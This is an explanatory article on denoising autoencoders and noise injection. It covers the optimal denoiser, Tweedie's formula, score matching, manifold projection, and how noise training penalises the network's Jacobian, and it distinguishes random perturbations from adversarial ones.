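# Denoising autoencoders and noise injection as a way to robust representations

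## What denoising training is and what it promises

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network trained to recover clean data from a randomly corrupted copy. For example, engineers might feed it a photograph with a quarter of the pixels blanked out and adjust its weights until its output is close to the original. They usually want the network's internal description of the picture rather than the restored picture itself, because they can pass that description to a classifier or another system. They hope the description will stay much the same whether or not pixels are missing. A more ambitious hope is that it will also stay the same when someone deliberately tampers with the input. These two hopes are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

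### Autoencoders, and the trouble with copying

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $f$ turns an input $x$, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, into a code $h = f(x)$. The decoder $g$ turns the code back into a reconstruction $r = g(h)$ of the same size as the input. The numbers in the code are the features. In the plainest version, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set out, each half consists of a matrix multiplication, an added offset and an optional squashing function $s$:

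$$f(x) = s(Wx + b), \qquad g(h) = s(W'h + b')$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together by gradient descent to minimize the reconstruction loss. For real-valued data, the usual loss is the squared error $\|x - r\|^2$. Training needs no labels because the input is its own target.

If the code has at least as many entries as the input, an autoencoder can reconstruct the input perfectly by copying it. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) explains that a low reconstruction error means the code keeps much of the information in the input, but a verbatim copy keeps all of it and is no more useful than the original. The older remedy is a bottleneck, a code with fewer entries than the input, so the network has to discard some information. With a linear encoder and decoder and squared error, a bottleneck finds the same subspace as principal component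 analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a stable code either. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder that turns a run of text tokens into a vector and rebuilds the tokens almost perfectly. At first, a minor change to the vector could make the decoder produce completely unrelated tokens. The decoder could get over 99.9% of tokens right from a substantially disturbed vector only after the training was changed, partly by randomly dropping pieces of the data.

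### Corrupting the input

Denoising leaves the size of the code alone and changes the task. Draw a clean example $x$, corrupt it to $x'$ by some random process $q(x'|x)$, run the encoder and decoder on $x'$, and compare the result with the clean $x$:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x'|x)} \left[\, \| g(f(x')) - x \|^2 \,\right]$$

The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs are averages, one over the data and one over the corruptions. Each time the training program reuses an example, it draws a new corruption of it. Copying the input no longer gives the lowest loss, because all the noise in $x'$ counts as error. To do better, the network has to use what clean data look like. The ideal output is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $x'$. After training, the encoder normally runs on inputs without added corruption.

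The same procedure works on a language model's token representations, the vectors it holds for each token at each layer. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained denoisers on a billion of these vectors. To carry out one training step with their recipe, we run text through a small Llama model and take the vector for one token at layer 7, which has 2,048 entries. We standardise it so that each entry has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data, which gives $x$. We then draw a noise vector $\varepsilon$ of 2,048 independent standard Gaussian numbers and a mixing level $t$ between 0 and 1. If $t$ is 0.3, the corrupted vector is $x' = 0.7x + 0.3\varepsilon$. We run the denoiser on $x'$, compute the squared difference between its output and the target, and adjust the denoiser's weights slightly to reduce it, leaving the language model unchanged.

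Returning $x'$ unchanged gives an average squared error of 0.18 per entry, and the best uniform rescaling of $x'$ reduces this to about 0.155. Reducing the error further requires using regularities in the vectors, such as entries that tend to rise and fall together. The hope is that the features will capture these regularities.

Luo and colleagues depart from the textbook version by training the network to output $\varepsilon - x$, the noise minus the clean vector, instead of $x$. The network also receives $t$, so either quantity can be computed from the other using $x' = x + t(\varepsilon - x)$, and the change amounts to weighting the noise levels differently. They wanted a diffusion model, a generator that starts from pure noise and cleans it up in small steps, for interpreting and steering language models, not for resisting attacks.

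### Kinds of corruption

In their 2010 paper, Vincent and colleagues considered three corruptions for numerical inputs. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every entry. Masking sets a randomly chosen fraction of the entries to zero. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a random fraction to the minimum or maximum value with equal probability. Masking and salt-and-pepper noise destroy some entries and leave the rest unchanged, so the network can restore the destroyed entries only by using their dependencies on the others. The team therefore thought these two corruptions probably make less sense for data with very few dimensions.

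Text needs its own kinds of corruption. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) use three, all applied to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Word dropout deletes them, masking replaces them with the model's special mask token, and synonym replacement swaps in alternatives from the WordNet dictionary. A strength setting between 0 and 1 fixes the fraction of content words affected. The researchers average the token representations from a frozen copy of the language model BERT to turn the clean and corrupted sentences into vectors of 768 numbers each. A small autoencoder then learns to map the corrupted sentence's vector to the clean one's, without rebuilding the sentence itself. They also add a contrastive loss, which pulls the codes of the two versions together and pushes the codes of different sentences apart.

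How the noise is added matters as well as its type. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025), which studies networks that compress images into codes for an image generator, compares adding noise on top of a code with mixing the code and the noise, as in the $0.7x + 0.3\varepsilon$ above. Mixing led to clearly better generated images. The paper's explanation is that added noise can leave the original signal dominant, so the network can take a shortcut close to plain copying.

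Denoising is also narrower than noise injection, which covers any random noise added to inputs or internal vectors, in training or in use. Training a classifier on noisy photographs with the usual labels is noise injection, but the classifier only has to get the label right and may discard everything else about the picture. A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole clean input. This distinction matters because many studies of noise and robustness involve no reconstruction, and their results don't automatically carry over to denoising, or vice versa.

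### What "robust" meant in 2008

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, proposed the method to help train deep networks, a problem that had little to do with security. At the time, deep networks trained from random starting weights did badly. They did better when the layers were first trained one by one on a task without labels, and the whole stack was then trained on the real task. This raised the question of what a good layer should compute. Vincent and colleagues, who first circulated their answer as a technical report in February 2008, suggested "robustness to partial destruction of the input", meaning that an input with pieces missing should get almost the same representation as the intact one.

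Their argument was informal. In something as redundant as an image, the structure worth capturing affects many pixels at once, so part of the image should be enough to recover that structure, much as people can recognise half-hidden objects. In the experiments, the training program corrupted images by setting a fixed share of randomly chosen pixels to zero.

As Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, LeCun and, separately, Gallinari and colleagues had already trained autoencoders to denoise in 1987. They wanted to build an associative memory, which returns a whole pattern when given a damaged one. The 2008 contribution was to use denoising to learn good features, and to apply it again at each layer.

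The title of the 2008 paper uses "robust" in an older sense that does not involve an adversary. Researchers described adversarial examples in deep networks only some years later, and the word then took on a second, much more demanding meaning.

### Perturbations and attacks

A random perturbation is a change to the input drawn from a fixed distribution without regard to the model. Gaussian noise is the standard example. A natural perturbation is one that occurs in ordinary use, such as a typing error, a synonym, or a smudged lens. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen, usually by computation, to make a particular model fail.

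In practice, natural and random perturbations are not clearly separated. Heydari and colleagues present their work as dealing with natural perturbations rather than attacks, but they use random ones as a substitute. A program picks the words to drop or replace at random, and they test with the same three procedures they train with. They also concede that strong edits may change what a sentence means, in which case it is no longer obvious that its vector should stay stable.

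The size of a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ can be measured in different ways. The $\ell_2$ size is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. If every entry of a 2,048-entry token representation shifts by 0.01, the $\ell_\infty$ size is 0.01 and the $\ell_2$ size is about 0.45. If only one entry shifts, by 0.45, the $\ell_2$ size is about the same but the $\ell_\infty$ size is 45 times larger. A claim of robustness "to small changes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

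The scale of the vectors matters too, since a change of 0.45 may be trivial for one model and severe for another. Some studies therefore state the size of the noise relative to the vector. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026), for instance, adds noise whose $\ell_2$ norm is between 5% and 100% of the embedding's. Neither measure applies directly to word edits, so people count the words changed.

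A static attack is fixed in advance or computed against the undefended model, then tried on the defended one. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system by an attacker who knows the defence. The difference matters a lot in neighbouring fields such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on a static benchmark let through few of its attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to selection, because the static figures come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable.

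*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives a milder example, involving attacks that try to tell whether particular data were in a training set. Removing telltale tokens cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but an attacker who knew about the removal raised it back to 0.694. Neither study involves a denoiser, but both show why a defence that has faced only static attacks has not been tested much.

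### Three claims

The case for denoising as a route to robustness consists of three claims, and people often state them in one breath.

One claim about denoising training is that the network learns to remove the kind of noise it was trained on. This is the claim the loss measures directly. It can be tested by corrupting new data in the same way and measuring the reconstruction error. It can also be studied theoretically, because there is an exact formula for the best possible denoiser.

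Denoising training does not guarantee that the features are stable under noise, because the loss compares the decoder's output with the clean input and does not include the code. Vincent and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a good representation "is expected" to be stable under corruption, which is a hope about the outcome of training. Denoising acts on the sensitivity of the reconstruction. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with the contractive autoencoder, which penalizes the sensitivity of the features themselves through the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of changes in the features per unit of change in each input coordinate. In an extreme case of denoising, the encoder passes the corrupted input through unchanged and a powerful enough decoder removes all the noise. The loss can be as low as ever, even though the features change exactly as much as the input does. Theory can explain how noise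 in training discourages sensitivity, but testing whether a given network's features are stable requires controlled experiments that compare the features, or the accuracy of a classifier that uses them, on clean and noisy versions of the same inputs.

Denoising training does not guarantee that a system's features are stable under attack. The loss is an average over random draws of noise, whereas an attacker looks for the single worst change within a size limit, so a system can have a low average loss and still fail badly in the worst case. Good results under random noise therefore don't establish stability under attack. Evaluations with adaptive attacks do provide evidence, but a successful attack refutes the claim of stability for that system, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker gave up too early. Ruling out attacks that nobody has tried yet requires a certificate, a proof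 that no perturbation below a stated size can change the system's answer. The proof holds only for that size and that way of measuring it.

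## What a denoiser computes, in theory

Training a denoising autoencoder minimizes an average squared error, which is simple enough that we can derive the best solution by hand. The derivation gives the whole reconstruction function $r(x') = g(f(x'))$, not the code. It assumes that the network can represent any function, that data are unlimited and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. No real network meets these conditions, but the solution shows what function training moves the network toward.

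### The best output is an average

Suppose the network receives a particular corrupted input $x'$. Many clean inputs could have produced it, some more probably than others. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x']$ be their average, weighted by those probabilities. If the network outputs $r$, its expected squared error on this input is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|r - x\|^2 \mid x'\right] = \|r - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - m\|^2 \mid x'\right].$$

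To get this, write $r - x$ as $(r - m) + (m - x)$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because $m - x$ averages to zero. The last term doesn't involve $r$, so no output can reduce it, and $\|r - m\|^2$ is smallest when $r = m$. The full loss averages this quantity over all corrupted inputs, and an unrestricted function can choose its output separately for each one. The best denoiser is therefore

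$$r^*(x') = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x'].$$

For example, suppose the clean data are $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and we add Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the network receives 0.5, the clean value was $+1$ with probability 0.73 and $-1$ with probability 0.27, so the output with the lowest expected squared error is $0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46$. No clean input equals 0.46, but answering 0.46 gives an expected squared error of 0.79, while answering $+1$ gives 1.08 because it is off by 2 in 27% of cases.

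The argument depends on the squared error but not on the type of corruption. With masked pixels, the best output is the average of all complete images that fit the visible part, so reconstructions tend to look blurry where several completions are plausible.

### Gaussian noise and the score

With Gaussian noise we can say more. Let each coordinate of the noise be independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Adding it blurs the density of the clean data, $p$, into a smoother density

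$$p_\sigma(x') = \int p(x)\, \varphi_\sigma(x' - x)\, dx, \qquad \varphi_\sigma(u) \propto e^{-\|u\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient of the bell curve $\varphi_\sigma(x' - x)$ with respect to $x'$ is the curve itself times $(x - x')/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(x') = \int p(x)\, \varphi_\sigma(x' - x)\, \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}\, dx.$$

Now divide both sides by $p_\sigma(x')$. The left side becomes $\nabla \log p_\sigma(x')$. On the right, by Bayes' rule, $p(x)\varphi_\sigma(x'-x)/p_\sigma(x')$ is the probability density of the clean input $x$ given $x'$, so the integral is an average over possible clean inputs:

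$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid x'] - x'}{\sigma^2}.$$

Rearranging gives the central formula, which statisticians know as Tweedie's formula:

$$r^*(x') = x' + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x').$$

The gradient of a log-density is its score, and it points towards more probable inputs. So the best denoiser adds $\sigma^2$ times the score of the blurred density to the corrupted input. This formula is exact at every noise level. In the two-value example, the blurred density has a score of $-0.038$ at 0.5, and $0.5 - 0.038$ gives the same 0.46 as before.

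*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) contains the same proof for corruptions that shrink the data as well as add noise. This covers the mixture $x' = 0.7x + 0.3\varepsilon$, which Luo and colleagues' recipe produces for token representations at $t = 0.3$. The score at $x'$ is minus the expected noise given $x'$, divided by 0.3, so a network that can predict the noise also gives the score.

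### The small-noise theorem

The score in the formula belongs to the blurred density, and what we would really like to know about is the data. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the two agree in the limit of small noise:

$$r^*_\sigma(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0.$$

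Here $o(\sigma^2)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\sigma^2$. For an ideal denoiser trained with little noise, subtracting the input from the output and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives approximately the score of the data. This is a bit surprising, since training uses only samples and not $p$ itself.

Their proof starts from the fact that the best output is an average of points near $x$, weighted by the data density at each. To first order, the density rises on one side of $x$ and falls on the other, so the average shifts towards the denser side. This shift is $\sigma^2 \nabla p(x) / p(x)$, or $\sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x)$.

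The theorem assumes squared error, Gaussian noise, an unrestricted reconstruction function, and a data density that is non-zero at $x$ and smooth enough for the expansion. The convergence is pointwise, so how small $\sigma$ must be for a good approximation can depend on $x$, and there may be no single $\sigma$ that works everywhere. Alain and Bengio reach the same limit from a related loss that adds a penalty on the sensitivity of the reconstruction.

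They also checked the result numerically on a one-dimensional density. They divided an interval into 1,000 points and let the output at each point vary freely, which removed any limit on what the network could represent. As they lowered $\sigma$ from 1.00 to 0.06, the estimated score approached the true one. They still found the reliance on vanishing noise "troubling". By Tweedie's formula, at any noticeable noise level the denoiser describes a blurred version of the data.

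### Denoising as score matching

Vincent had already connected denoising with the score in *A Connection between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (2011). Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, fits a model by making its score agree with the data's score. The score doesn't depend on the constant that makes a density integrate to 1, so score matching avoids having to compute that constant, which is often impossible. However, the data's score is unknown, which makes it difficult to match directly.

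As Alain and Bengio summarise the argument, Vincent replaced the unknown score with a target that can be computed for each training pair. Given a clean $x$ and its corrupted copy $x'$, the target is $(x - x')/\sigma^2$. If $\psi$ is the model's score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\psi(x') - \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\, \mathbb{E}\left\|x' + \sigma^2 \psi(x') - x\right\|^2.$$

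The right side is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary denoising loss for a network that outputs $x' + \sigma^2\psi(x')$. The left side amounts to score matching against the blurred density, because the targets for a given $x'$ average to the blurred score. The two losses differ only by a constant factor and a term that doesn't involve $\psi$, so any $\psi$ in the family that minimizes one also minimizes the other. This holds at any noise level, even for a small network that can't reach the ideal solution.

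Vincent's result assumes that $\psi$ is the gradient of a single function, which an ordinary encoder and decoder don't guarantee. For $r(x) - x$ to be a gradient, the Jacobian of the reconstruction has to be symmetric. In the one-hidden-layer network that Alain and Bengio used, this would force the decoder's weight matrix to be the transpose of the encoder's. They got much better results without that constraint, and since their theorem doesn't require it, they suggest not worrying too much about the network's exact form if it is flexible enough.

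These results don't carry over directly to masked pixels or deleted words, where there is no smooth density to differentiate. Alain and Bengio left discrete data as an open question. *From Denoising Diffusions to Denoising Markov Models* (2022) uses a generalised version of score matching to extend Vincent's equivalence to arbitrary kinds of data, provided the corruption and its reversal can be written as random processes that change the data step by step according to known rules. The arrows in the next picture, though, require continuous data.

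### Arrows pointing back to the data

By Tweedie's formula, an arrow from any input $x'$ to the denoiser's output $r^*(x')$ points in a direction in which the blurred density increases. Researchers often assume that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a thin, lower-dimensional region of the input space. For example, almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. If this assumption holds, the arrows point back towards the manifold.

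Suppose the data are spread out along a straight line in the plane, and $x'$ is at distance $a$ from it. The blurred density falls off away from the line as $e^{-a^2/2\sigma^2}$, so its score has size $a/\sigma^2$ and points straight at the line. The denoiser's correction is $\sigma^2$ times the score, so it has length $a$ and moves $x'$ onto the line. The density hardly changes along the line, so the denoiser makes almost no correction in that direction.

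For curved manifolds the same holds approximately when the noise is small. *Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for data on a compact, smooth manifold without a boundary. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $x' + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x')$ approaches the nearest point on the manifold, and its Jacobian approaches the projection onto the tangent directions, which run along the manifold. The mapping therefore removes nearly all of a small perturbation off the manifold but preserves one along it almost unchanged.

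Alain and Bengio tested this by training a network. They placed 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, added noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, and trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest part of it, and on the curve they shrank to almost nothing. They trained the network several times and showed the two results that looked best, so the plots demonstrate that a network can learn this field but don't establish that it does so reliably.

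The arrows also shrink halfway between two arms of the spiral. On each side of the midline they point to the nearer arm, so they have to pass through zero where they change direction. A small reconstruction change therefore doesn't prove that an input is typical. Alain and Bengio's analysis contradicts some earlier work that treated reconstruction error as a measure of how improbable an input is.

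These midlines matter for robustness. If we differentiate the average $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x']$, the Jacobian of the best denoiser turns out to be

$$\frac{\partial r^*}{\partial x'} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid x')}{\sigma^2},$$

the spread of the possible clean inputs divided by the noise variance. Where two distant groups of data are both plausible sources, that spread is large. Take the clean values $-1$ and $+1$ again, now with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. At $x' = 0$ the best output is 0, and at $x' = 0.1$ it is 0.38. The denoiser has made the perturbation almost four times larger. It has made no mistake, since 0.38 really is the best guess under squared error. So even a perfect denoiser isn't insensitive to small changes everywhere.

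### The linear case in numbers

If the data are Gaussian, everything can be calculated exactly. Centre the data at zero and consider one direction at a time, choosing the directions that principal component analysis would find. Say the clean data have variance $v$ in some direction. The blurred data have variance $v + \sigma^2$ there, and the score of a Gaussian is minus the coordinate divided by its variance. Tweedie's formula then gives, for that coordinate,

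$$r^*(x') = x' - \sigma^2\, \frac{x'}{v + \sigma^2} = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\, x'.$$

The denoiser multiplies the coordinate by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, and because the operation is linear, it multiplies any perturbation by the same factor. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the factor is 0.8 for a direction of variance 4 and about 0.01 for a direction of variance 0.01. A perturbation of size 0.5 therefore shrinks to 0.4 in the first direction and to about 0.005 in the second.

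| Data variance $v$ | Factor at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Factor at $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Factor at $\sigma^2 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The noise level acts as a threshold. The denoiser keeps most of the input's variation in directions where the data vary much more than the noise, and removes most of it where they vary much less. Raising $\sigma$ removes more perturbations but also more of the data. The remaining squared error in a direction of variance $v$ is $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is 0.8 for the direction of variance 4 and about 0.01 for the direction of variance 0.01. The error without denoising is 1 in each direction, so most of the denoiser's gain comes from the direction in which the data barely vary.

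So a denoiser removes perturbations in directions where the data hardly vary, and keeps most of a perturbation that resembles ordinary variation in the data. In photographs of handwritten digits, it removes isolated speckles. Writers often make strokes longer or more slanted, so the denoiser mostly keeps these changes, even if a longer stroke turns one digit into another.

The factor $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ does not depend on labels, so if two classes differ along a direction of low variance, the denoiser shrinks that difference by the same factor as a perturbation. A fixed classifier trained on clean data then receives a much smaller perturbation, but a classifier trained on the denoiser's output can learn to multiply the shrunken coordinate by 101 and regain its old sensitivity. A linear denoiser with all factors above zero loses no information and leaves the ratio of perturbation to signal in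 each direction unchanged. Only a denoiser that maps different inputs to the same output, as projection onto a manifold does, removes the perturbation.

### Where the ideal solution stops applying

The formulas describe the function with the lowest loss. A trained network can differ from that function, partly because the loss weights each corrupted input by how often training produces it, so errors on very rare inputs add almost nothing to the loss. For example, in a direction perpendicular to a flat manifold, Gaussian noise moves a point by five or more standard deviations less than once in a million draws. The ideal function is defined at that distance, but the training data barely constrain the network there.

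Alain and Bengio show a network that failed in this way. Its arrows were reasonable near the spiral, but the training noise was so small that few examples landed further out, and there the arrows pointed in arbitrary directions. They warn that such a field can contain a false attractor, a point away from the data where paths that follow the arrows get stuck. In their experiments, training with enough examples of larger corruption typically removed the problem. But in another experiment, on a curve in ten dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ already seemed to make the network learn the blurred density instead of the original. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore means balancing blur near the data against bad arrows far from it.

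*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives that, with a fixed training set $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and unlimited fresh noise, the blurred density is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each training example. The best denoiser for that density outputs an average of the training examples, with weights proportional to $e^{-\|x' - y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the closest example, so a network that minimized its training loss would return the training image nearest to its input. Denoisers are useful because they fall short of that optimum and produce plausible images that weren't in the training set, which the theory of the ideal denoiser can't explain.

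The manifold picture also conflicts with the small-noise theorem. Data that lie exactly on a curve in the plane have no density in the plane, because a curve has no area. So $\nabla \log p$ doesn't exist, and strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover Alain and Bengio's own spiral. Tweedie's formula still holds because the blurred density exists, but the correction has a different limit as the noise shrinks. For data with a smooth density, the correction at a fixed point shrinks with $\sigma^2$. For data on a manifold, a point at distance 0.1 from the manifold needs a correction of about 0.1 however small the noise, because the score grows as $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the score has a size of about 1,000. Real images are probably somewhere between the two cases.

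### Error, sample size and crossing manifolds

*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (Yan, Lai and Liao, 2026) addresses how much data a network needs to get close to the ideal denoiser. It proves upper bounds on the error of denoisers trained on $n$ pairs of clean and noisy data, assuming that the clean data lie on a compact, smooth manifold of dimension $d$ inside a space of dimension $D$. For a grey-scale image, $D$ is the number of pixels and $d$ is roughly the number of ways the images can vary.

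They hold the expected squared length of the whole noise vector fixed. Call it $s^2$, so the variance per coordinate is $s^2/D$. The noise also has to be small compared with the manifold's reach $\tau$, the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A sphere's reach is its radius, and a flat plane's is infinite. For a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1 with $s < q\tau$, the expected squared error is at most

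$$C\, D^2 \log^3 D \; n^{-2/(d+2)} \log^4 n \;+\; \frac{4}{(1-q)^2}\, \frac{d\, s^2}{D} \;+\; 12DB^2\, e^{-\frac{D}{4}\left(\sqrt{2q^2\tau^2/s^2 - 1}\; -\, 1\right)^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the clean coordinates and $C$ doesn't depend on $n$ or $D$.

The term with $n$ is the error from learning on a finite sample. The main result is that its exponent depends on $d$ and not on $D$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this term takes 4 times as much data when $d = 2$ and 64 times as much when $d = 10$. If the exponent depended on $D$ instead, halving the term for a small digit image, with $D = 784$, would take $2^{393}$ times as much data. The exponential term covers the rare draws in which the noise moves a point too far away for the nearest point to be unique.

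The middle term is the noise along the manifold, which projection can't remove. It is small because random noise spreads evenly over all $D$ directions, and only $d$ of them lie along the manifold. With $d = 10$ and $D = 784$, those directions contain 1.3% of the noise energy, before the constant factor. A perturbation directed along the manifold would have all of its energy in those $d$ directions.

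These bounds show how the error scales but don't predict its size. With $D = 784$, $d = 10$ and 60,000 examples, the first term is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ times the unspecified constant $C$, while the squared error between two images with pixels from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 784. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum within a class of networks that grows with $n$.

The same bound holds for several manifolds, perhaps one for each digit, as long as they are far enough apart. If they intersect, Yan and colleagues need an extra term, $8DB^2 p_r$, where $p_r$ is the share of clean data within a distance $r$ of an intersection. For a fixed $r$, this term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. If the noise has erased the difference between two manifolds, the denoiser can't determine which one a point came from, even with more data. They illustrate this by adding two independent draws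 of strong noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 per pixel, to a clean handwritten 1. The denoiser reconstructs a 1 from one noisy image and a 7 from the other.

In a simpler experiment, a denoiser trained on two crossing line segments had the highest error a short distance from the crossing. At the crossing, the segments share a point, so choosing the wrong one adds no error. Far away, the right segment is obvious. In between, the segments are distinct, but the noise is large enough to obscure which one a point came from. This is the midline problem again, with the plausible sources on different segments.

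The experiments on sample size are less convincing than the theorem. For circles, spheres and similar shapes, Yan and colleagues divide the error by $\log^4 n$ before fitting, and the result falls with $n$ at close to the predicted rates. For the circle, the fitted exponent is $-0.67$ against a theoretical $-2/3$. But the $\log^4 n$ factor comes from their upper bound, and real errors needn't contain it. For images, they fit the raw error and convert the exponents into "effective dimensions", which range from 6.6 to 10.0 for the MNIST digits. Dividing by $\log^4 n$ here too would lower the 10.0 to about 1.5. The estimates also change with the noise level, falling for digits and rising for photographs of faces as the noise increases, although a manifold's dimension shouldn't depend on the added noise. The estimates still support the weaker conclusion that images behave as if they had far fewer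 dimensions than pixels.

In their proof, Yan and colleagues construct a network whose output is close to the nearest-point projection onto the manifold for every input within the allowed distance. So a network can remove every sufficiently small perturbation off the manifold, up to a small error. However, their guarantee for the network found by training covers only the average error under Gaussian noise.

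## How noise penalises sensitivity, and what it leaves free

The formulas for the ideal denoiser give the best possible output. A separate calculation shows that, for any smooth network, a little input noise adds a penalty on the network's Jacobian to the training loss. This penalty is the main theoretical reason to expect noise training to produce insensitive networks. However, it applies to the reconstruction and only indirectly to the features, which come from a middle layer.

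### Deriving the penalty

Take a clean input $x$ and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. For small noise, we can approximate entry $k$ of the reconstruction by a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$r_k(x+\varepsilon) \approx r_k(x) + \sum_i J_{ki}\,\varepsilon_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j\, \frac{\partial^2 r_k}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

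Here $J_{ki}$ is the Jacobian's entry for output $k$ and input $i$. Now subtract the target $x_k$, square, sum over $k$ and average over the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, and so does each product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ unless $i = j$, when it averages to $\sigma^2$. Leaving out terms of order $\sigma^4$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\|r(x+\varepsilon) - x\|^2 \approx \|r(x) - x\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_k \big(r_k(x) - x_k\big)\, \Delta r_k(x),$$

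where $\Delta r_k = \sum_i \partial^2 r_k / \partial x_i^2$ measures curvature. So training on noisy inputs is roughly the same as training on clean ones with two additions, a Jacobian term and a curvature term. The usual shorthand for the sum of squared Jacobian entries is $\|J_r\|_F^2$.

For a network that copies a 784-pixel image, the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the sum of its squared entries is 784. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the penalty is 7.84, which is exactly the expected squared length of the noise that the network copies to its output.

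Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this expansion for networks trained on noisy inputs to predict any target, and credited Webb with obtaining it in 1993. Bishop worried that the curvature term can be negative without limit, so a program that minimized the expansion directly could keep lowering the loss by increasing the curvature. He argued that the term can be dropped when the noise is small, because the best network's output is then close to the average target for each input, and the error that multiplies the curvature averages out to almost nothing. This leaves only the Jacobian term, which is a form of Tikhonov regularization, where a penalty on a function's derivatives is added to the loss.

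### When the curvature term really drops out

This argument has a gap, because a term can be zero at a point and still have a slope there, which shifts the minimum. Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly over a long interval and the target is $x^2$. Away from the ends, the best output for a noisy input $x'$ is the average of $x^2$ given $x'$, which is $x'^2 + \sigma^2$. If we instead minimize the clean squared error plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared slope, the best function is $x^2 + 2\sigma^2$. The Jacobian penalty alone therefore moves the solution twice as far as the noise does. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) also concludes that input noise adds penalty terms "related to, but distinct from" those of regularization.

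A denoising autoencoder's target is $x$ itself, so as the noise shrinks the best function approaches the identity, which has no curvature. The reconstruction error and the curvature are then both of order $\sigma^2$, and dropping the curvature term, which contains their product, leaves the best function unchanged to that order. This requires a network flexible enough to nearly copy its input. If a narrow code keeps the reconstruction error large, the curvature term can still matter.

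Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that the second-derivative term may encourage high curvature where the outputs overshoot or undershoot on average. They give this term the same weight as in the formula above, whereas Bishop's printed version has an extra factor of ½, apparently a slip. They also note that a small Jacobian guarantees flatness only right next to a training point, since the slope is also zero at the top of a narrow peak. Their experiments with digit classifiers suggest that the Jacobian term accounts for much of the benefit of noise. On MNIST, the test error was 1.82% with neither noise nor penalty, 1.33% with input noise and 1.31% with a Jacobian penalty, though networks with similar error rates may still compute different functions.

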